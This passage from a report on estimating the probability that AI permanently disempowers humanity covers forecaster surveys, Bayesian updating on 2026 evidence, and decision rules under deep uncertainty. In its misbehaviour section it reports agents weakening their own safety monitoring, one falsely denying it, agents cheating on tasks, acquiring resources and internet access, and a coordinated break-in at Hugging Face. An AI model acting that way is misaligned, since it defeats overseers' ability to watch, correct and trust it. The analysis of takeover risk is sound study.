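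The panel has become more confident that AI will matter a great deal. In the eighth survey, which ended in May 2026, forecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rating rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance. The scale measures importance, not danger, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

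In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. These dates therefore correspond to an overall chance of roughly 40% by about mid-century (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. Superforecasters now seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022, although the earlier question used a different definition and different people may have answered it.

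Experts and superforecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The panel also predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was close to both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

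### Deaths and disempowerment

These exercises mostly measure deaths, which is their main limitation for estimating P(disempowerment). If AI systems took over every government in 2040 and kept everyone alive, the correct answer to the tournament's questions about catastrophe and extinction would be no, as would the answer to LEAP's catastrophe question. The million-year collapse in *Roots of Disagreement* would not cover this case either, unless the economy or the population also collapsed.

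Extinction is one form of disempowerment, so P(disempowerment) must be at least as high as the probability of extinction by AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is therefore consistent with a P(disempowerment) of 1% or 50%. The catastrophe figures do not set a minimum, because an AI disaster could kill a tenth of the population and leave the survivors in control.

Many of the reasons for the low estimates also apply only to AI killing everyone, not to AI taking control. In the tournament, sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. An AI could govern the world and leave those people alone. One concerned participant in the 2023 study lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe partly because they had come to think a takeover without such a catastrophe was more likely, so their estimate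 of the chance of losing control may not have fallen.

One question in the study was close to disempowerment. Participants estimated when AI would become the main force shaping the future, with a power advantage over people at least as large as the one people had over other species in 2023. This resembles Dung's comparison with chimpanzees. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Someone who expects this by 2045 presumably sees at least a 50% chance of it by then, yet the concerned group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 20%. Many of them must have expected people to survive after AI became dominant.

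Those dates do not translate directly into a probability of disempowerment. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question included people who defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, or who carefully choose AI successors. Some participants did not consider AI dominance a bad outcome. The sceptics' date is even less informative about this century, since someone who answers 2450 could give AI dominance by 2100 a 1% chance or a 40% chance.

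LEAP has asked about some political harms, but mainly those in which people rule other people. The experts in the ninth survey gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of today's largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This report's definition of disempowerment by AI excludes rule by human dictators. The tenth survey was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) lists a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress, but people could live longer whether or not they still controlled their future.

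Forecasters can estimate the probability of loss of control when asked. The superforecasters who rated Carlsmith's premises gave answers that implied a low probability. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group that has done well in public forecasting contests, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe came before the advanced AI. This is more than ten times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe in 2022. Some of the gap may exist because the two groups forecast different outcomes, but Samotsvety's members may also be more worried about AI.

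### From short-run skill to distant events

Even a well-chosen question about 2100 would test forecasters far beyond the period in which they have shown skill. Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from geopolitical questions that were resolved within two years. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. On some subjects, experts can still beat simple historical averages when forecasting 25 years ahead, but they are much less accurate than at two years, and nobody has measured how much skill remains at 75 years.

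Short-run questions also tend to reward people who expect little to change. In the 2022 tournament, the formula that assumed no change did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly or about unlikely events, which did not happen. A forecaster who expects continuity can build an excellent record on questions like next year's electricity supply, but could still be seriously wrong about a technology that breaks the pattern.

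A longer list of successes would help less than one might expect, because small probabilities are hard to tell apart. Suppose a forecaster considers 38 unrelated disasters, as many as the tournament's resolved questions, and none of them happens. If each had a 0.38% chance, the probability of seeing no disasters would be

0.9962³⁸ ≈ 0.87.

If each had a 3% chance, it would be

0.97³⁸ ≈ 0.31.

Thirty-eight results in which the event did not happen would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than three to one. Forecasters cannot build up even that much of a record on human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

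## Revising an estimate as AI systems change

Nobody will know before 2100 which forecasters were right, but anyone can revise an estimate as AI systems change. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence, reduces the task to judging how likely an observation was if AI is going to disempower humanity and how likely it was if AI is not.

### The likelihood ratio

If AI permanently disempowers humanity in 10 of 100 equally likely futures, P(disempowerment) is 10%. Suppose a certain kind of incident would happen by the end of 2026 in 60% of those 10 futures and in 30% of the other 90. If it happens, 6 of the 10 and 27 of the 90 remain possible, so the probability rises to 6/33, or about 18%.

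The likelihood ratio here is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. It measures how much more expected the observation is if the bad outcome is coming than if it is not. The quickest way to use it is with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, and a ratio of one half lowers them to 1 to 18, or about 5%. Even frightening news leaves the estimate at 10% if its ratio is 1.

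If an incident would raise the estimate, its absence has to lower it. In the example, a year without the incident would leave 4 bad futures and 63 others, lowering the estimate to 6%. Before the year began, the forecaster had a 33% chance of ending at 18% and a 67% chance of ending at 6%, for a weighted average of 10%. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith recalled overhearing someone who would accept evidence as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort, which meant that evidence could only raise that person's estimate.

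A quiet period often justifies only a small reduction in the estimate, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about sending Western weapons to Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and under the second the chance is zero. Someone who initially considers the theories equally likely, and then sees three new types of weapon arrive without a nuclear strike, should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. Similarly, the release of three AI models without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if each release was unlikely to cause one anyway.

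### Capability

AI systems can work alone for much longer than they could a year ago. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by METR's measure, the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

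Progress in hacking has been even more striking. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat the new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test on a more secure simulated network whose designers had not planted a way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had.

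Some readers will worry that the hardest test lasted only months, but sceptics can point to the conditions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Sceptics can also cite *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

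Evidence of growing AI capabilities supports a higher estimate, but only up to a limit. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace to explain why. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. If they pass the place where a "no waterfall" sign would have stood and see no sign, they know there is a waterfall, and their chance of dying rises to 10%. It cannot rise further until they learn something about the waterfall's size.

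Progress in AI is mainly evidence that AI capable of taking control will exist. Someone who already gave that an 80% chance can raise their estimate of the probability of losing control by at most a quarter on this evidence alone. Someone who gave it 13%, as superforecasters did for AGI by 2070 in the 2022 tournament, could raise theirs almost eightfold without changing their mind about how dangerous such AI would be. Rapid progress also bears somewhat on the danger itself, because it leaves less time to prepare.

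### Deployment

To take control, an AI system would need access as well as ability, and people are granting that access. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

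Personal agents should barely change an estimate, since almost everyone expected companies to sell them if they worked, and users can disconnect their accounts. The Anthropic figure deserves more weight. A worried reader sees a way for a misaligned system to influence later ones, and a process that will be harder to stop as people come to depend on it. A sceptic can answer that people still supervise the work and that the 26% relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The estimate should rise, but a ratio much above 1.2 would be hard to defend.

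### Misbehaviour

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

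People who worry about AI think the summer's incidents showed systems pursuing goals that nobody had given them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, obtained resources and internet access, and sacrificed themselves for the group. Sceptics reply that the agents were still trying to score well on a test. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) thinks people can switch off today's systems once they find them, and that the world is nowhere near having agents that hack into data centres to copy themselves and survive. But he also worries that the companies can fail to see what their systems are doing, which makes his view less reassuring.

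This seems the most informative of the four kinds of evidence, because it bears on what AI systems will try to do. Someone who thought ordinary training reliably produces obedient systems should revise their estimate a good deal, perhaps by a ratio of 2, while someone who had long expected systems to exploit badly designed tests should revise it less. Many observers did not revise their estimates at all after the July break-in at Hugging Face, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained. That is consistent only if they considered such an event about equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous.

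### Correction

People have also responded, sometimes in costly ways. OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it expanded its safeguard testing. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within days.

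A sceptic about the risk can fairly say that this shows a safety process working. A worried reader will answer that OpenAI had trained a leading model that failed its tests, and that it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, the result may be safe or may just be good at passing. The leaders' statements are weaker evidence than the cancelled release because leaders give up little by making them. When a reporter in Washington asked Altman about deceleration, he said he "wouldn't use the word", though he accepted the need to pace development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. Overall, this evidence supports a modestly lower estimate.

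The table gives illustrative ratios for two readers who both start at 10%.

| Evidence from 2026 | Mainly bears on | Worried reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether AI could take control | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Deployment | Whether AI could take control | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Misbehaviour | Whether AI would try | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Correction | Whether people would stop it | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Product | | 2.8 | 0.92 |
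| New estimate | | 24% | 9% |

Two reasonable people can therefore see the same year's events and revise their estimates in opposite directions. If they list their likelihood ratios, they can at least see where they disagree, which in this case is mostly about what the misbehaviour means.

### Evidence about permanence

Disempowerment has to be permanent, and almost nothing that happened in 2026 is evidence about whether humanity will lose control permanently. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model. Even a worried person should have expected that, because hardly anyone thought a 2026 system could resist determined humans indefinitely. Recovery from these incidents was likely whether or not humanity eventually loses control, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

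This gap matters because Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether a trillion-dollar AI disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. Evidence about hacking and cheating can raise both their estimates without bringing them closer together. An incident that governments tried for months to end without success would bear on this disagreement, as would a very damaging one that they ended quickly and kept from recurring.

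### Counting one cause many times

Suppose a reader gives each of OpenAI's 19 cases a modest likelihood ratio of 1.2 and multiplies them all. The result is 1.2¹⁹, or about 32, which raises an estimate from 10% to 78%. The multiplication is valid only if each case is a separate piece of evidence. If the same training flaw caused all 19, then after seeing the first case, the reader should expect the other 18 in good and bad futures alike. The combined ratio is then still about 1.2, and the estimate rises to 12%.

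The right figure is probably much nearer 12%. The cases come from OpenAI, mostly over two months, and their number depends partly on how much the company chose to publish. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, but it should count as a single event because investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had been communicating and working together. Incidents at other companies add more evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens across all the major developers, so the problem does not come from one firm's mistakes. But these companies use similar training methods, so their incidents may share causes. METR wants them to investigate the root causes of serious incidents, which would also help forecasters work out how many separate causes there are.

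A forecaster can avoid this error by taking the incidents in order and asking how surprising each one is given those before it. The same rule applies to good news. Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei, so their support does not add two more independent signs that the industry will slow down.

### Keeping the number while the date approaches

An estimate with a fixed date should usually fall as the date gets closer and nothing happens. If someone gives a 10% chance of disaster by 2036, spreads it evenly over the decade and sees no disaster by 2031, about 5% remains. If they still say 10% in 2031, they are claiming that the remaining years are twice as dangerous as they first thought. New evidence could justify keeping the estimate at 10%, and so could a belief all along that nearly all the danger would come late, but they should say which reason applies.

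The end date of "within the next decade" moves every time someone repeats the phrase. Retelling can also shorten the period. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade and soon afterwards describes it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. That change more than doubles the implied risk per year. Old figures also stay in use. In September 2026, Wright's *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* listed a 2023 estimate among current ones. Emmett Shear, who was briefly the head of OpenAI, had given it before almost everything described in this section.

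### People who changed their minds

Well-known forecasters have mostly revised their views of when powerful AI will arrive. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) reviewed arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very rapid progress that year. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but the large jump he had considered possible did not come. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warnings of extinction, also pushed back his timeline, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). A delay of a few years greatly lowers the estimated probability of losing control by 2030 but only slightly lowers the estimate for 2100.

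On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. By early March, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but the working week that Faisal reported in November is at the top of her January range.

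The incidents of the summer changed some people's views of the danger itself. The first reason given in the blog post *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) is that AI systems are "already out of control". Another writer says in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* that they had found the arguments intellectually convincing since 2022 but privately doubted that a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years.

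Carlsmith's essay is about this second kind of change. If people already believed that such things would happen, seeing them should not move their estimates much, and a large jump suggests that the earlier number ignored part of what they believed. He includes himself. His 2021 estimate of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once dangerous AI systems existed. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that when they arrived, and concluded that 5% had been too low. He recommends imagining the evidence in advance. His example in 2023 was GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Someone with an 80% chance of finding it "scary smart", who would then put doom at 50%, and at 10% otherwise, should already have been at

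0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42.

A published revision can also have little to do with events. One blogger's P(doom) rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in the year to 2026, but the blogger's estimate from the arguments alone rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Most of the change came from dropping some of the discounts applied to that estimate and giving less weight to superforecasters. Applying the new method to the old 37.5% would have given about 15.5%. The incidents made the blogger more hopeful about one step, because they suggested that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually and that people would react to it.

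## Stating and using an estimate under deep uncertainty

Revising an estimate requires a starting estimate, and those of informed people range from 0.01% to 99.9%. With a fair die, by contrast, everyone agrees that the six faces are equally likely, so the probability of a six is one in six. Anyone who doubts this can throw the die 600 times and count the sixes. If money depends on the throw, everyone also agrees on how much a loss would cost.

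Deep uncertainty exists when informed people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. They disagree about all three when judging whether humanity will lose control to AI. Between them, Carlsmith, Soares and the superforecasters disagreed about how to divide the question into steps, how likely each step was, and whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

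Most real risks are harder to estimate than the roll of a die but easier than extinction by AI. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe this spectrum in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for setting prices. The probability that Greece would leave the euro was harder to estimate, because a forecaster would get different answers by comparing it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the probability of extinction by AI much harder still to estimate.

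### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of existential risk, though not to researchers or companies making them. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for existential risk from AI.

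Forecasters looking for a record of similar events have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

Another is a tested theory. Asteroids are the exception among existential risks, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

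The last is proven skill at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports the true probability, and the other never reports less than 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score. By the same formula, each would still need about ten thousand if the second never reported less than 10%. A good record on ordinary questions therefore cannot show that someone's small probabilities are accurate.

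This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as established. It is somewhat weaker for disempowerment than for extinction, because many groups have lost power to others, though none of those cases involved all of humanity or a machine. One of their supporting claims, that anyone who insisted on using the numbers should prefer superforecasters to AI experts, now looks weak because the two groups have since proved about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions.

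Shendruk cited the argument after Evan Hubinger gave his figure in September 2026, and added that averaging many baseless numbers only produces a single baseless number. But besides saying that nobody knows, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

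### An outcome that depends on choices

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts that the risk is real but finds the "probability of doom" badly misleading, because people's choices can make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated hearing people at AI companies use the term fatalistically, as if they were forecasting the weather rather than discussing the results of their own work. He calls it a conceptual hazard, a concept that can lead people into mistakes merely by being used.

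Forecasters can meet much of this objection by giving conditional estimates. A doctor can tell a smoker the risk of lung cancer for people who quit and for people who do not, without predicting which the patient will do. Someone might put P(disempowerment) at 20% if companies continue as they are and at 15% if governments require a certain safety test. A government considering the test needs to know that difference of five percentage points. A single overall figure combines the two estimates with a guess about what the government will decide.

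An overall figure can even make a necessary precaution look pointless. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined that astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and humanity was certain to deflect it. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, but only because people were going to act. The reader thought the problem was worse for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, so nobody can say what a world without precautions would look like. This difficulty seems to matter less than the reader thought, because a decision requires comparing two policies that people might adopt, and neither has to be a world without precautions.

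### Refusing to give a number

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends publishing researchers' guesses by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. Policy decisions, she writes, are already "big bets on guesses about the future". A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully has to guess how large its benefits are compared with its dangers. Without a survey, the guess comes from whoever makes the decision, and they may never state it.

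In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a similar point about risk management in general, noting that the available probabilities are often imprecise and contested and have to come from experts' qualitative judgments. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have only these rough estimates to work with.

Nielsen's behaviour shows that a person can reject a numerical estimate and still make a judgment about the risk. In November 2026 he took his well-known online textbook on neural networks offline because he did not want to help train people to work in this field. nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, quotes him as explaining that AI systems "pose a significant risk of catastrophe". That is reason enough to withdraw a textbook, but "significant" could mean 2% or 50%, and a government considering a more expensive measure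 would want to know which.

These replies show that somebody has to judge how large the risk is, but not that a percentage improves the judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Grace's view is closer to theirs than the argument suggests, because she regards the survey answers as rough and would often rather people used them as a reason for a dedicated study than acted on the exact figures.

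Even an accurate estimate can leave out what people need to know to prepare. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfect, but they had not considered that people would get that power from laptops and game consoles. An estimated 10% chance of disempowerment has the same limitation, because it leaves out how the disempowerment would happen. A sudden takeover might call for better ways to shut systems down, while a gradual loss of influence would call for changes to politics and ownership.

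### One number, a range or a corrected number

Suppose someone thinks the risk could be anything from 0.1% to 40%, and spreads their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1–1% seems as likely to contain the right answer as 1–10%. Their median is then 2% and their mean is about 6.7%, and they could publish either as their single estimate.

Cost-benefit analysis should use the mean, because it gives the high possibilities their full weight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to inflate forecasts, since common scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean, while the median may be closer to what we ordinarily call someone's belief. That is a good reason for forecasters to say whether they are reporting the mean or the median, but not for a government to base its decisions on the median.

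A person can also report the range without deciding how likely each value in it is. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Someone who knows only that an urn of 1,000 balls contains between 1 and 400 red ones can say that the chance of drawing a red ball is between 0.1% and 40%. For AI this is probably more honest than "6.7%". But the ends of the range are guesses too, and a range this wide narrows slowly as evidence comes in. Evidence that doubles the odds, for example, would change it to between 0.2% and 57%.

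A third way is to start with a model's answer and correct it for the possibility that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a model puts the risk of disempowerment at 0.1%. A reader thinks the model is 90% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it is not. The total is

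0.001 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1%. That is eleven times the model's answer, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure. Flaws are at least that common. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities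 below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

Some low estimates for AI have the same weakness. A commenter on the forum post *ai might kill everyone* guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million, starting from the typical mammal species' lifespan of around a million years. But none of those other species built AI. If there is a 1% chance that this makes their history a poor guide, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is at least 0.1%, ten thousand times the commenter's figure.

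Allowing for the chance that an argument is unsound lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of disempowerment, and a reader thinks it is 80% likely to be sound and would put the chance at 20% if it were not. The reader's overall estimate is then about 83%. Moderate estimates hardly change unless the reader's estimate without the argument is very different.

The formula's weak point is the fallback figure, which was 10% in the first example. A fallback of 1% would have given a total of 0.19%, and 30% would have given 3.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can supply this number, since it applies when the model has failed. The formula still relies on a guess, but it makes the guess visible. Ord and colleagues suggest finding a second, independent argument. If two arguments both support 0.1% and each has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, there is only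 a 1% chance that both are wrong, and the total with a 10% fallback drops to about 0.2%. Arguments about AI are rarely so independent, because the same people read and discuss them all.

### Three ways to decide

Whether any of this matters depends on what someone has to decide. Consider a safety measure that costs 1% of what is at stake and cuts the risk of disempowerment by a quarter. Expected value, the most common method, multiplies the size of each gain or loss by its probability and adds up the results. If the risk is r, the measure saves r/4 of what is at stake, so it is worth buying when

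r / 4 > 1%, which means r > 4%.

The next table compares it with a second measure that has the same effect at a hundredth of the cost. All figures are percentages of what is at stake.

| Risk without the measure | Expected saving | Net gain at a cost of 1% | Net gain at a cost of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025% | −0.975% | +0.015% |
| 4% | 1% | 0 | +0.99% |
| 40% | 10% | +9% | +9.99% |

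Someone with a range of 0.1% to 40% cannot tell from expected value alone whether to buy the expensive measure, because it is worth buying only above 4%, which falls inside the range. Using a single number gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the number was chosen. The measure is worth buying at the mean of 6.7%, but not at the median of 2% or the corrected estimate of 1.1%. The cheap measure is worth buying anywhere in the range, because its threshold is only 0.04%.

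Precaution means protecting against the worst case. One version takes the highest risk in the range, here 40%, and buys the expensive measure. Price defends a milder version, in which the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the 1986 Space Shuttle *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure per 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. Serious accidents happen on about one in ten million commercial flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

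Nobody could show that a new AI system met that limit because, as Ord and colleagues' formula implies, the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far higher than one in ten million. Taken literally, the limit would rule out advanced AI permanently. The principle works better as a reason to investigate a danger than as a condition for allowing a technology.

Precaution can also support opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would increase existential risk, so their worst case includes the restrictions. They and Price each place the burden of proof on the other side. Price uses an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so dangerous, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI risk should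 be handled the way an emergency room handles a possible heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor reason more like the court, because the policies they have in mind would take away people's freedom. Each approach seems right for a different kind of decision. A small chance of losing control is enough to justify funding research, but a ban needs better evidence.

A robust choice is one that does reasonably well across the whole range, like the cheap measure in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies of this kind, which are compatible with many estimates of the risk and helpful even if it is negligible. *ai might kill everyone* reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. It puts the chance of doom at only a few percent, says a philosopher friend's estimate of 30% isn't crazy, and argues that people should do more whichever estimate is right.

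The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways added that policies should also be good ones if the risk is high. Robust choice is weakest here. If the risk is 40%, the cheap measure reduces it only to 30%, which is still terrible. A government that adopts only the measures everyone can accept is acting as if the risk is low. One remedy is to compare regrets. Buying the expensive measure when the risk is 0.1% wastes just under 1% of what is at stake, while failing to buy it when the risk is 40% loses 9%. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should therefore buy it.

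Another remedy is to find out more before deciding. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates urges organisations that fund AI safety to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The sums support this. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. Buying the expensive measure without knowing which gives an expected net gain of about 4% of what is at stake. Someone who found out first would buy it only in the high-risk world, for an expected net gain of 4.5%. The information is therefore worth up to half as much as the measure costs, if it arrives in time.

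### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected value can give too much weight to tiny probabilities when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose someone values the future at 10¹⁶ lives, counting everyone who might ever be born, and a stranger claims that an experiment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending it. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of effort over a claim nobody can check. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If the value of the future is infinite, any probability above zero of losing it outweighs every ordinary concern.

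Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of reasoning convinces some people that AI should be society's top priority. They add that the problem arises even without infinities. With billions of lives at risk, even a 1% chance seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore matters enormously, but nobody can establish that kind of difference.

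Price gives two replies. The first is that decision-makers can ignore a claimed danger if no credible expert supports it, so they can ignore the stranger's claim. The second is that the probabilities many AI researchers report are far from tiny. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can conclude that it is serious without placing an astronomical value on the future, because 10% of the people alive today is more than 800 million. The second reply does not help anyone who considers the risk one in a million and worries only because of future generations. They should probably be suspicious of their arithmetic, since a small change in an unverifiable number would reverse their conclusion.

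### An economic model of P(doom)

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk would be worth taking for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI makes every important decision. If its aims match human interests, consumption grows by 30% a year. If they do not, everyone dies immediately, and the planner values that future at zero.

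The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. The model measures the benefit of consumption C, expressed as a multiple of what people need to survive, as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ stands for aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and the benefit keeps growing without limit. When θ is 1.5, which the economists consider realistic, the benefit can never exceed 2, however rich people become. A planner who already has most of that has little reason to gamble.

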